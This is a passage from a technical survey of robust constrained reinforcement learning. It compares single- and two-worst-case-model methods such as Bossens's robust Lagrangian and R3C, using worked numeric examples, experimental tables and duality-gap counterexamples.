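The left-hand inequality holds because every model in the set has a return at least as high as the lowest return and a cost no higher than the highest cost. For every model, including the one that minimises the Lagrangian, the return minus $\lambda$ times the cost is therefore at least the left-hand expression. The right-hand inequality holds because the minimum is taken over a set that includes the real dynamics.

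In version A, crossing has return $10p$ and cost $p$, so the quantity to minimise is $(10-\lambda)p$. The worst model is $p = 0.4$ when $\lambda$ is below 10 and $p = 0.8$ when $\lambda$ is above 10. The table again leaves out $\lambda d$.

| λ | Worst return minus λ times worst cost | Worst-case Lagrangian | True Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
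| 20 | −12 | −8 | −7 |

The worst-case Lagrangian is the tighter of the two bounds because it never combines the return of one model with the cost of another. If $\lambda$ is a real price, such as a fine for each violation by the driverless car, a designer wants this bound because it limits how low the car's return can be after fines.

With a budget, however, the sum can be high while the cost is over the limit. At $\lambda = 10$ the bound is exact, but it gives no information about cost, because every value of $p$ gives the same Lagrangian. If the cost of crossing is 0.8 rather than 0.4, the extra return exactly offsets the extra cost.

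Some simple algebra does recover a cost bound, but it needs another quantity. Write $W$ for the worst-case Lagrangian without the constant, and $J^{\max}$ for the highest return of the same policy under any model in the set. Rearranging the right-hand inequality gives

$$J_c^{\text{real}} \le \frac{J^{\max} - W}{\lambda}.$$

In version A, $J^{\max}$ is 8. At $\lambda = 5$ the bound is $(8-2)/5 = 1.2$, which is useless because no crossing can cost more than 1. At $\lambda = 10$ and above, the bound is 0.8, the true worst-case cost. In general, the bound exceeds the worst-case cost by at most the spread of possible returns divided by $\lambda$, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes it tight. But finding $J^{\max}$ requires a second model that is optimistic about return.

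### How the multiplier falls to zero

Both of Bossens's algorithms update $\lambda$ using the cost of episodes simulated with the model that is worst for the Lagrangian. This goes wrong in version A. Suppose the agent can cross with any probability $x$ between 0 and 1, and chooses the best $x$ for the current $\lambda$.

When $\lambda$ is below 10, the worst model is $p = 0.4$. Crossing adds $0.4(10-\lambda)$ to the Lagrangian, which is positive, so the agent always crosses. The predicted cost of 0.4 is below the budget of 0.5, so $\lambda$ falls. When $\lambda$ is above 10, crossing lowers the Lagrangian in every model, so the agent does not cross, the predicted cost is zero, and $\lambda$ also falls. $\lambda$ therefore ends at 0 from any starting value, and the agent always crosses, at a true cost of 0.7.

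The model that would have revealed the problem, $p = 0.8$, is the worst one only when $\lambda$ is above 10, where the agent has no reason to cross. A policy that learns slowly may keep crossing for a while at a high $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ will rise during that time. $\lambda$ will start to fall once the policy has learned to stay put.

By the agent's calculation, it has solved a problem with value 4. This is the dual value, the minimum over $\lambda$ of the best worst-case Lagrangian. With the constant $0.5\lambda$ restored, the best worst-case Lagrangian is $4 + 0.1\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 10 and $0.5\lambda$ above that, so the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$.

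The robust constrained problem has a lower value. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) both define this problem so that each constraint must hold under its own worst-case dynamics. Here the constraint is $0.8x \le 0.5$, so the agent may cross with probability at most 0.625. Its worst-case return is then at most $0.625 \times 4 = 2.5$, so no policy that meets the budget under every model can guarantee a return of 4.

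The reason is that taking the worst case over models changes the shape of the Lagrangian as a function of $\lambda$. For a fixed model and policy, it is a straight line. If the policy is over budget in that model, the line slopes down, so a multiplier updated to reduce the Lagrangian keeps rising, as it should. Taking the worst case over models turns the line into a peak. For the policy that always crosses, the worst-case Lagrangian is $4 + 0.1\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 10$ and $8 - 0.3\lambda$ beyond it. A multiplier that starts above 10 rises without limit, correctly marking the policy as unsafe, but one that starts below 10 falls to zero. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty of solving the robust Lagrangian to the search over dynamics inside it.

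Version B doesn't have this problem because $p = 0.4$ gives both the lowest return and the highest cost. It is therefore the worst model at every $\lambda$, and the left-hand inequality in the chain becomes an equality. The multiplier settles at 6.67, where the agent is indifferent between crossing and staying, and the agent crosses 83 per cent of the time on average. Whenever one model is the worst for both return and cost, it is also the worst for the Lagrangian, so Bossens's method is as safe as a method with two models.

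### Updating the multiplier with the worst-case cost

A small change repairs version A. The policy still trains in the model that is worst for the Lagrangian, but $\lambda$ responds to a separately computed worst-case cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\bigl(\max_p J_{c,p}(\pi) - d\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Below $\lambda = 10$ the agent always crosses, the worst-case cost is 0.8, and $\lambda$ rises. Above 10 the agent stays put and $\lambda$ falls. It therefore settles around 10, with the agent switching between crossing and staying. The upward and downward steps balance when the average crossing probability satisfies $0.8x = 0.5$, which gives $x = 0.625$, the solution of the robust constrained problem. Under the true dynamics this mixture earns 4.4 at a cost of 0.44.

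The budget holds more generally, by a short argument. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\alpha$ times the excess of the worst-case cost over the budget. Adding up $K$ updates shows that the average worst-case cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\lambda_K}{\alpha K},$$

where $\lambda_K$ is the final multiplier. The extra term shrinks to zero as long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, and it does if some policy stays under budget by a fixed margin in every model. By the cost bound derived above, once $\lambda$ exceeds the range of possible returns divided by that margin, any policy that maximises the worst-case Lagrangian is within budget in every model, so $\lambda$ falls. In version A the returns range from 0 to 8 and staying put leaves a margin of 0.5, so $\lambda$ can't keep rising past 16.

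This argument assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each $\lambda$ and computes the worst-case cost exactly. The guarantee applies to the average over rounds, so the agent has to pick one of its $K$ policies at random at the start of each episode. The last policy alone may be the one that always crosses. The argument shows that the mixture is safe, but not that it has the best worst-case return, although it happens to in version A.

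The repair also means giving up the single model. The agent needs the cost-worst model alongside the Lagrangian-worst one, if only to adjust $\lambda$.

### Bossens's experiments

Bossens compared six algorithms. Three use sorting to find a worst-case model, one for the Lagrangian, one for the return ("robust value") and one for the cost ("robust constraint"). The others are Adversarial RCPG, a constrained method that trains without a worst-case model, and a plain policy-gradient method that uses neither a worst-case model nor the cost. Bossens trained each algorithm for 5,000 episodes, repeated every training run 20 times, and then tested the policies on altered dynamics.

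One task was the inventory problem from the previous section, with 100 steps per episode and a budget that lets orders exceed the purchasing limit by about one item every ten steps. The tests covered nine patterns of demand.

The other two tasks use a five-by-five grid, where the agent has to reach the opposite corner quickly. In both tasks, test A varies how often a move succeeds. In Navigation 1, six grey cells each cost 1 and the budget is 3. Test B alters the outcomes of randomly chosen moves. In Navigation 2, grey cells cost 0.1, red cells cost 1, and the budget is 0.4. In test B, half of all moves fail, and each failure sends the agent in a direction chosen to be harmful.

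The score is the penalised return, which is the return minus 500 times any excess of cost over budget. Higher is better.

| Test | Adversarial RCPG | Robust Lagrangian | Robust value | Robust constraint | Constrained, not robust | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,058.6 | 31.8 | −3,843.1 | −7,812.0 | −3,977.0 | −28,092.3 |
| Navigation 1A | −76.7 | −190.5 | −4,825.8 | −200.0 | −133.6 | −9,443.7 |
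| Navigation 1B | −71.9 | −273.9 | −4,751.3 | −735.3 | −123.5 | −8,686.0 |
| Navigation 2A | −48.1 | −316.8 | −275.7 | −30.6 | −259.1 | −512.4 |
| Navigation 2B | −1,437.2 | −1,451.0 | −1,825.0 | −1,259.3 | −1,681.6 | −2,395.5 |

No choice of model is best on every task. The Robust Lagrangian is far ahead on inventory, Adversarial RCPG is far ahead on Navigation 1, and robust constraint comes first on Navigation 2. Adversarial RCPG is the most consistent, ranking first or second in every row, although its error margin on inventory (±1,341.6) overlaps with those of robust value and the non-robust method.

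On Navigation 1, the constrained method without robustness beat all three sorting methods, which never found a path to the goal. Bossens's explanation is that the sorting methods learned paths that avoid the grey cells but come no closer to the goal. In test A, robust constraint scored −200 with no variation, which is what an agent would get if it lost a point per step and spent all 200 steps avoiding the grey cells. Training was much smoother with the adversary, which starts from the estimated dynamics.

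He attributes the results on Navigation 2 to the smaller uncertainty set and shorter episodes, which made the worst case easier to learn from. Reaching the goal was then less of a problem than avoiding the costly cells, so being robust about cost helped.

The inventory result is harder to explain. Bossens started $\lambda$ at 50 with a learning rate of 0.0001 that shrinks during training. With a budget of 6, even a policy with zero cost could have lowered $\lambda$ by only about 7 over the whole run. When $\lambda$ is at least 43, exceeding the purchasing limit by one item outweighs the profit on many items, so the worst model for the Lagrangian should be close to the cost-worst one, except where next states have equal cost. Yet robust constraint scored worst of all the constrained methods. The gap may come more from how the algorithms train than from which worst case they target. Because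 $\lambda$ changed so slowly, this experiment also couldn't have shown the slide to zero that occurs in version A.

The tests measure robustness but don't check the bounds. For Navigation 2, Bossens estimated the dynamics from 10,000 episodes in which every move succeeded, which gave an uncertainty set with an L1 radius of at most 0.085. When half the moves fail, the test dynamics are at an L1 distance of about 1 from that estimate, far outside the set, where no worst-case model guarantees anything. He also tested each policy by always taking its most probable action. In the crossing, this would turn a safe policy that crosses with probability 0.625 into one that always crosses.

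### A successor with mirror descent

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the worst-case Lagrangian but optimise it with mirror descent, which takes gradient steps with a penalty for moving too far from the previous solution. They use mirror descent for both the policy and the model, and handle several constraints at once. They call the practical version MDPO-Robust-Lagrangian. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

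The starting objective is the right one for a budget. It scores each policy by its worst case over models and multipliers together, so a policy that exceeds the budget in even one model scores infinitely badly. However, the algorithm searches for the worst model at the current $\lambda$, then uses the cost in that model to update $\lambda$.

Their convergence theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees that the average cost over training, measured in the models the algorithm used, meets the budget to within an error $\varepsilon$. The number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. In version A, the algorithm would use only the model $p = 0.4$ once $\lambda$ is below 10. The cost in that model is 0.4, which meets the budget, but the real cost is 0.7.

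The theorem also requires a narrow uncertainty set, with an L1 radius of the order of $(1-\gamma)/(\alpha \log|\mathcal{A}|)$. Here $\alpha$ is now the weight on the policy's movement penalty and equals $2\gamma^2 m/(1-\gamma)^3$ for $m$ constraints. With one constraint, two actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the radius is about 7 billionths, up to an unstated constant. In a set that narrow, it would hardly matter which model the agent chose. The radii in Bossens's inventory and first navigation tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.9.

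A variant called the augmented Lagrangian makes $\lambda$ respond more smoothly. The weight on cost is $\lambda$ plus a multiple of the current excess over budget, and $\lambda$ never falls below the same multiple of the current slack. If the multiple is 1, $\lambda$ in version A stops at 0.1 instead of 0. But the predicted excess is −0.1, so the weight on cost is still $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$ and the agent always crosses.

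The experiments used a cart balancing a pole under a speed limit and two inventory tasks, one of them with three kinds of stock. Bossens and Nitanda tested the policies on dynamics ranging from the centre of the uncertainty set to its edges, which is a fairer test of robustness than Navigation 2B. The table gives the average penalised return after the longer of two training periods and, in brackets, the lowest score in any tested environment.

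| Method | Cart and pole | Inventory | Three-stock inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 36.1 (−17.8) | −838.1 (−939.1) | −1,138.5 (−5,469.1) |
| Not robust, augmented | 35.0 (−28.3) | −838.0 (−938.8) | −1,146.3 (−4,663.6) |
| Robust | 37.3 (12.3) | −932.5 (−1,117.7) | −2,198.4 (−5,525.9) |
| Robust, augmented | 36.5 (13.1) | −838.0 (−939.7) | −928.3 (−3,117.7) |

On the cart, training against the worst-case Lagrangian made little difference to the average score but raised the lowest score considerably. The effect was present after a tenth of the training, when the lowest score was 25.3 with robust training and 8.6 without. By the end of training, a simpler Monte Carlo method did even better on this measure, with lowest scores of about 22 with or without robust training.

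On the single-stock inventory task, robust training did not improve the scores, and without the augmented multiplier it made them worse. None of the methods met the budget on average. On the three-stock task, plain robust training nearly doubled the average loss, while the augmented version had the best average and the best minimum score. Bossens and Nitanda caution that their many test environments may not include the worst one in the set.

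## Two worst-case models, one for return and one for cost

A multiplier that responds to the worst-case cost kept version A of the crossing within budget, but the agent needed a second model to compute that cost. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, gave the agent two worst-case models from the start. Their objective, Robust Return Robust Constraint (R3C), is

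$$\max_\pi \; \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p'\in\mathcal{P}} J_{c,p'}(\pi) \le d.$$

The model with the lowest return and the model with the highest cost come from the same uncertainty set, but they can be different models.

### Two Bellman updates

R3C predicts return and cost with separate Bellman updates. In state $s$, where the policy takes action $\pi(s)$, they are

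$$V(s) \leftarrow r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \inf_{p}\, \mathbb{E}_p[V(s')],$$

$$V_c(s) \leftarrow c(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sup_{p'}\, \mathbb{E}_{p'}[V_c(s')].$$

The inf and sup are the lowest and highest values over the models the set allows for that state and action. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to the same fixed point from any starting values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 updates reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size. If the set is rectangular, the fixed points are the lowest return and the highest cost from each state. Both bounds are valid if the set contains the real dynamics.

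For a given policy, neither bound depends on the multiplier $\lambda$. The agent learns $V$ and $V_c$ with two separate critics (networks that estimate values) and combines them as $V - \lambda V_c$ only to improve the policy. In Bossens's methods, the predicted cost rose with $\lambda$. R3C also updates $\lambda$ with the worst-case cost, as the repair for version A does.

A variant called Robust Constraint (RC) keeps the worst case for cost but predicts return with the nominal (unperturbed) model. It therefore gives an upper bound on cost but no lower bound on return. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest it for tasks where changes in the dynamics affect cost much more than return.

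Each additional constraint has its own worst case, as in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, so an agent with three cost budgets may need four models, one for return and one for each cost.

### The crossing with two models

Let the agent in version A cross with probability $x$ and otherwise stay put. The worst-case return in the set is $4x$, at $p = 0.4$, and the worst-case cost is $0.8x$, at $p = 0.8$. The budget of 0.5 allows $x$ up to 0.625, and the worst-case return is highest at that limit. The table compares this solution with other designs. For RC, the nominal model is the middle of the interval, $p = 0.6$.

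| Design | Probability of crossing | Predicted return | Lower bound for every p in the set? | True return | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3C | 0.625 | 2.5 | yes | 4.375 | 0.4375 |
| RC | 0.625 | 3.75 | no | 4.375 | 0.4375 |
| Cost-worst model only | 0.625 | 5.0 | no | 4.375 | 0.4375 |
| Return-worst model only | 1 | 4.0 | yes | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| True p known | 0.714 | 5.0 | not needed | 5.0 | 0.5 |

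R3C, RC and the cost-worst model choose the same policy because all three check the budget at $p = 0.8$. They differ only in the return they predict. A designer who used the cost-worst model alone would expect a return of 5.0 but get 4.375, or only 2.5 if the true probability were 0.4. Here the second model corrects only the predicted return.

The second model changes the policy when the two models differ on which policy within the budget has the highest return. Suppose that instead of staying put, the agent can take a detour with a certain return of 6 and no cost. In the cost-worst model a crossing returns 8, so an agent with only that model crosses as often as the budget allows, takes the detour otherwise, and expects 7.25 in total. If $p$ were 0.4, this mixture would earn 4.75. In the return-worst model a crossing returns only 4, so an agent with both models always takes the detour and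 is sure of 6. The true return of a crossing is 7, so the mixture would have earned 6.625, which is 0.625 more than the detour. The models differ in the same way for any detour with a return between 4 and 8.

In version B, $p = 0.4$ is the worst model for both return and cost, so a second model changes nothing, and the guaranteed return is 3.3.

### Can both worst cases happen?

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* kept only one worst-case model because the same trajectory produces both the reward and the cost. In version A, no single model produces both worst cases. The policy that crosses with probability 0.625 has its lowest return, 2.5, when $p = 0.4$, but its cost is then 0.25. Its highest cost, 0.5, occurs when $p = 0.8$, which gives a return of 5.

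This is a sound objection to adding the two worst cases, and it is why the worst-case Lagrangian gave a tighter bound on return minus weighted cost.

A budget is different because it has to hold whichever model turns out to be real. It holds for every model exactly when it holds for the model with the highest cost, whatever the return is in that model. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* that a policy that solves the R3C problem therefore meets the budget under every model in the set. The guarantee on return is separate, and both guarantees can hold even if no single model has both the lowest return and the highest cost.

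However, Mankowitz and colleagues assume a rectangular set, so impossible combinations can loosen each bound on its own. Suppose the drone from the earlier example incurs a cost of 1 for each late leg. The expected cost is 1 for every steady wind, but the rectangular bound combines the worst wind for each leg and gives $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. With a budget of 1.2, the agent would reject a safe flight.

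### From an uncertainty set to three simulators

Large control tasks have too many states for the agent to solve the inner problem exactly at each one. Mankowitz and colleagues replaced the set with three versions of a physics simulator, chosen by hand, such as carts with pole masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the nominal simulator.
2. All three simulators compute a next state from the same state and action.
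3. The return critic learns from the next state with the lowest return value, and the cost critic from the one with the highest cost value.
4. The agent improves its policy with the combined value and adjusts $\lambda$ with the worst-case cost.

The highest expected cost over three models is also the highest over all random mixtures of them, since an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The guarantee therefore covers a world that switches at random between the three pole masses, but it doesn't cover a fixed pole mass of 0.3, even though 0.3 is within their range.

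Choosing the worst of three sampled next states also differs from choosing the worst of three models. Suppose all three simulators had $p = 0.7$ in version A and drew their outcomes independently. The lowest of the three returns would be 10 only if all three crossings succeeded, so the return estimate would be 3.4 instead of 7, and the cost estimate would be 0.97 instead of 0.7. Both errors are conservative, and they vanish if the simulators are deterministic.

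The critics' estimates could also be too high or too low because the agent never continues an episode from the perturbed next states. The critics must therefore estimate return and cost from states the agent may rarely visit. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the agent receives only single next states from the perturbed simulators and may not meet the constraint in them. If the cost critic's estimate is too low, it is no longer an upper bound.

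Theoretical work still depends on simulators. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) assumes that the agent can query a simulator, and describes guarantees on the amount of data needed without one as an open question even for unconstrained problems.

### What the 2020 experiments found

Mankowitz and colleagues trained a non-robust constrained agent on ten tasks and then altered the physics. The larger the change, the lower the agent's return and the further its cost exceeded the limit.

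They then compared several methods on six tasks. Three involved swinging up a pole on a cart, with changes to the pole's mass or to the damping of the cart or the joint. Two used a two-legged walker with altered thighs or torso, and one used a four-legged robot with altered shins. The constraints limited speeds or joint angles. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a maximum return of 1,000. They ran each method on top of two existing control algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, with five runs of each.

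The table gives average results in altered environments that the agents had not trained on. Overshoot is how far the average cost per step exceeded the limit.

| Worst case used for | D4PG: return | D4PG: overshoot | DMPO: return | DMPO: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Return and cost (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

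On these tasks, using a worst case for return alone raised the return but hardly reduced the overshoot, while using a worst case for cost reduced the overshoot by more than a third. Compared with RC, R3C mainly increased the return, by about 50 with D4PG and 78 with DMPO. The reported spreads are wide, between 57 and 93 for return and about 0.04 for overshoot, so the differences between R3C and RC are suggestive at best.

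With D4PG, a softer version of R3C, which averaged the return over the three simulators instead of taking the lowest, came close, at 723 and 0.12. It did worse when the changes to the physics were large.

R3C still broke the constraint, and an overshoot of 0.10 is large when the limit is 0.1 or 0.115, as it was on five of the six tasks. These violations don't contradict the theory, because none of the 55 test environments matched a training simulator. 39 of them lay outside the range that the three simulators spanned, including every test for the four-legged robot and the walker's torso. The experiments show that the training helps in environments outside the training set, but they don't test whether the guarantee holds for the simulators in that set.

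On the walker with altered thighs, the robust agents had the opposite problem and stayed far below the cost limit. Their multipliers $\lambda$ remained above zero even though the nominal cost was within the limit, because $\lambda$ depended on the worst-case estimate. In the agents without a worst-case cost estimate, $\lambda$ soon fell to zero, and they then broke the constraint in an altered environment.

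### Worst cases without extra simulators

In 2023, Queeney and colleagues kept the R3C objective but removed the need for several simulators. Their agent records ordinary transitions in one environment. One neural network then alters the recorded next states to lower the return value, and another alters them to raise the cost value. The altered states are used only to train the critics, so the agent never has to act in a dangerous environment.

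The size of the change determines the uncertainty set. In the experiments, this size is the squared relative change in each movement, averaged over the coordinates of the state. If the driverless car moved 10 metres along a line, a limit of 0.01 would allow anything from 9 to 11 metres. The return critic might learn from a car that moved 9 metres and the cost critic from one that moved 11. Unlike a KL set, this set can include next states that the original model rules out.

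The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the best alterations of this kind reproduce the true worst cases over the set. A trained network may not find the best alteration, though, and would then underestimate the worst-case cost. In experiments on simulated robots with safety constraints, the method was much safer than standard methods.

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) replaces the set with a probability distribution over models. The agent gives more weight to models with low return when it predicts return, and to models with high cost when it predicts cost. Suppose that every $p$ between 0.4 and 0.8 is equally likely in version A and that the agent averages over the worse half. It then uses $p = 0.5$ for return and $p = 0.7$ for cost, and crosses 71 per cent of the time. This is less cautious than R3C,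 but if $p$ were 0.8, the cost would be 0.57, which is over budget. The paper proves that the method is equivalent to two separate worst cases over reweighted versions of the distribution, so its guarantee covers averages over models, not each model individually.

### When an attacker corrupts the observations

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has the same asymmetry between return and cost but addresses a different threat. The dynamics stay the same while an attacker corrupts what the agent observes. The corruption can grow from step to step, for example when the attacker shines an increasingly bright light into a car's camera.

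TCRL calculates which actions the corrupted observations could cause the policy to take, and its cost critic is meant to base its estimate on the one with the highest cost. TCRL has no worst-case critic for reward. Instead, it limits the correlation between successive rewards and how fast their distribution changes, to make the reward function harder for the attacker to learn. Like RC, TCRL aims for an upper bound on cost and offers no lower bound on return.

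The printed equations for the cost estimate are inconsistent. The definition takes the maximum over actions, but the training target and the proof take the minimum. A critic trained with the minimum would estimate cost from the least harmful action and could underestimate it, so an implementation should use the maximum.

On four simulated tasks, TCRL had the lowest cost and the highest return under the growing attack. Its cost was 1.6 against 29.3 for the next-best method on the task with the largest proportional gap, and 2.4 against 2.7 on the task with the smallest. Under a simpler attack that only maximises cost, a rival trained against that attack had a lower cost than TCRL on all four tasks. Removing TCRL's worst-case cost critic raised the cost on one task from 1.6 to 27.6 and changed the return by about 1 per cent.

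### Limiting the damage of each update

R3C bounds the return and cost of a given policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the next policy will be better or safer. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) calls R3C heuristic for this reason. The paper's own method, robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO), also uses two worst-case models, but it limits how much each update can change the policy.

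RCPO expresses the constraint as a utility that must stay above a threshold. If the utility of a step is 1 minus its cost, this is the usual budget, and the model with the lowest utility is the cost-worst one. Each update has two steps:

1. Find the return-worst model for the current policy, and choose a nearby policy that does better in it.
2. Find the cost-worst model for the current policy, and move the new policy by the smallest amount that brings its estimated worst-case cost within budget.

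Comparing two policies is awkward because each has its own return-worst model. Sun and colleagues compare them in the new policy's return-worst model. There the new policy earns its worst-case return and the current policy earns at least its own, so the difference can't overstate the gain in worst-case return. But RCPO can't identify this model before choosing the new policy, so it uses the current policy's return-worst model instead.

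A theorem limits the harm from this substitution. If the current policy meets the budget, one update can lower the worst-case return by at most

$$\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{2\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

Here $\delta$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, $M$ is the largest ratio between a state's visit rates under two models in the set, and $\epsilon_r$ measures how far the new policy's actions differ in value from the old policy's. The worst-case cost can exceed the budget by at most a similar expression plus any error in finding the model with the highest cost. The result only limits how much worse the policy can get, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a guarantee of improvement.

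The limit is also very loose. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and the smallest possible $M$ and $\epsilon_r$, the theorem allows the worst-case return to fall by 200,000, although no return can exceed 100. To keep the possible fall below 1, $\delta$ would have to be about $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$, which is so small that the policy would hardly change.

RCPO did much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Sun and colleagues tested it on three small problems against a constrained method that ignores model error and a robust method that ignores the constraint. In a betting game and on a slippery frozen lake, only RCPO met the constraint throughout training. On a chain of 40 positions, all three methods met it, and RCPO earned a higher return than the non-robust method. In a larger task, in which a simulated robot must gather green apples and avoid most of the red fruit,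 RCPO met the constraint under random disturbances and earned a much higher return than two non-robust methods.

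## Optimising against two worst cases

R3C and Sun and colleagues' robust constrained policy optimization both evaluate a policy by two worst cases, but neither guarantees that the agent will find the best policy within budget. Such guarantees exist for ordinary CMDPs, but their proofs rely on return and cost coming from the same environment.

### Why one environment makes the problem tractable

In a single environment, the Lagrangian is simply the return of a modified reward:

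$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\bigl(c(s,a) - (1-\gamma)\,d\bigr).$$

The last term adds up to $\lambda d$ over an episode, so for a fixed $\lambda$ the agent faces an ordinary decision problem. Dynamic programming solves it by choosing the best action in each state.

The single environment also justifies the search for $\lambda$. Let $\nu_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The Lagrangian is the sum of $\nu_\pi(s,a)\,r'(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so it is linear in these visit counts. Any average of two achievable sets of visit counts is also achievable by some policy. Under these conditions a standard minimax theorem gives

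$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0} \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda).$$

The left-hand side is the value of the constrained problem, because a policy that exceeds the budget scores minus infinity. The right-hand side is the dual value, which an agent searches for by adjusting $\lambda$ during training. This equality is called strong duality.

With two worst cases, the Lagrangian becomes

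$$\min_{p} J_p(\pi) - \lambda\Bigl(\max_{p'} J_{c,p'}(\pi) - d\Bigr).$$

With two worst cases, the objective combines visit counts from two environments, and no single modified reward reproduces it. An action may raise the return in one environment and the cost in the other, and the right compromise depends on how often the agent reaches that state in each environment. Dynamic programming fails because those frequencies depend on what the policy does in other states.

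The crossing is too simple to show the problem. In version A, the worst-case return, $4x$, and the worst-case cost, $0.8x$, are both linear in the crossing probability $x$, so the dual value, reached at $\lambda = 5$, equals the best guaranteed return of 2.5. The single-model Lagrangian had a dual value of 4.

### A gap that no multiplier closes

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves that strong duality can fail when return and cost have separate worst cases. Its counterexample needs only two states and two actions, with one uncertain probability. (The printed definition of the gap subtracts in the wrong order, so the gap it defines can never be positive.)

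A machine with the same layout shows how the gap arises. Each step it runs earns 1 but also costs 1 because of overheating. At each step the agent can let it run or try to pause it. Pausing succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.2 and 1. A paused machine earns and costs nothing, and it starts again one step later. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 9.

If pausing always works, the machine runs less and the return is lowest. If it works only a fifth of the time, the machine runs more and the cost is highest.

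| Probability of trying to pause | Lowest return | Highest cost | Lagrangian at λ = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 0.62 | 6.4 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |

The best policy within budget tries to pause 62 per cent of the time and guarantees a return of 6.4. But the dual value is 6.9, and no multiplier makes the agent choose this policy. When $\lambda$ is below 3.1 the agent never tries to pause, and when it is above 3.1 the agent always tries. At 3.1, never trying and always trying both do better than trying 62 per cent of the time. If the agent knew the probability of a successful pause, return and cost would fall in proportion to each other and the gap between 6.4 and 6.9 would disappear.

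The positive result in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024) is consistent with this gap because it concerns a different set of policies, in which the agent draws a policy at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. For the machine, the agent could choose "never pause" in 34 per cent of episodes and "always try to pause" in the rest. The worst-case cost is then $0.34 \times 10 + 0.66 \times 8.5 \approx 9$, and the guaranteed return is 6.9, so the gap closes.

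This also works beyond the machine example. In any one model, the return and cost of such a mixture are linear in the mixing probabilities. The lowest return across models is therefore concave in those probabilities and the highest cost is convex, so strong duality holds as long as some mixture stays strictly under budget. However, the budget holds only on average over draws. In about a third of episodes, the machine never pauses and incurs a cost of 10.

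The agent also has to run the mixture as designed, choosing one policy at the start and keeping to it. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* objects that Zhang and colleagues treat the mixture as a single policy with averaged action probabilities, which can behave very differently. Suppose a lock opens if the agent presses the same button twice. "Always left" and "always right" both open it every time, and so does a mixture that chooses between them at the start. A policy that picks a button at random for each press opens it only half the time. The paper also notes that Zhang and colleagues assume R-contamination, a special kind of uncertainty set in which the real dynamics follow the estimated model except for a fixed fraction $R$ of the time, when the next state can be anything.

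Another way to close the gap is to change the objective. A 2024 paper by Ghosh penalises only the excess over the budget:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_p J_p(\pi) - \lambda \max\Bigl(0,\; \max_{p'} J_{c,p'}(\pi) - d\Bigr).$$

The ordinary Lagrangian also rewards an agent for staying below the budget, which is why "always try to pause" scored so well. Without that reward, any $\lambda$ above 3.6 makes the compromise the best policy. But Ghosh assumes that another procedure can solve the maximisation over policies, which is also hard.

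### Gradients that cancel

Without dynamic programming, the usual fallback is policy gradient, which repeatedly makes small changes to the action probabilities in the direction that improves the objective fastest. Theorem 1 of *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* shows that even with only two models, this method can get stuck. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy is better than all its neighbours but worse than the best policy by at least

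$$\frac{3\gamma H}{16}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 1.7, on a scale where the highest possible cost is 10.

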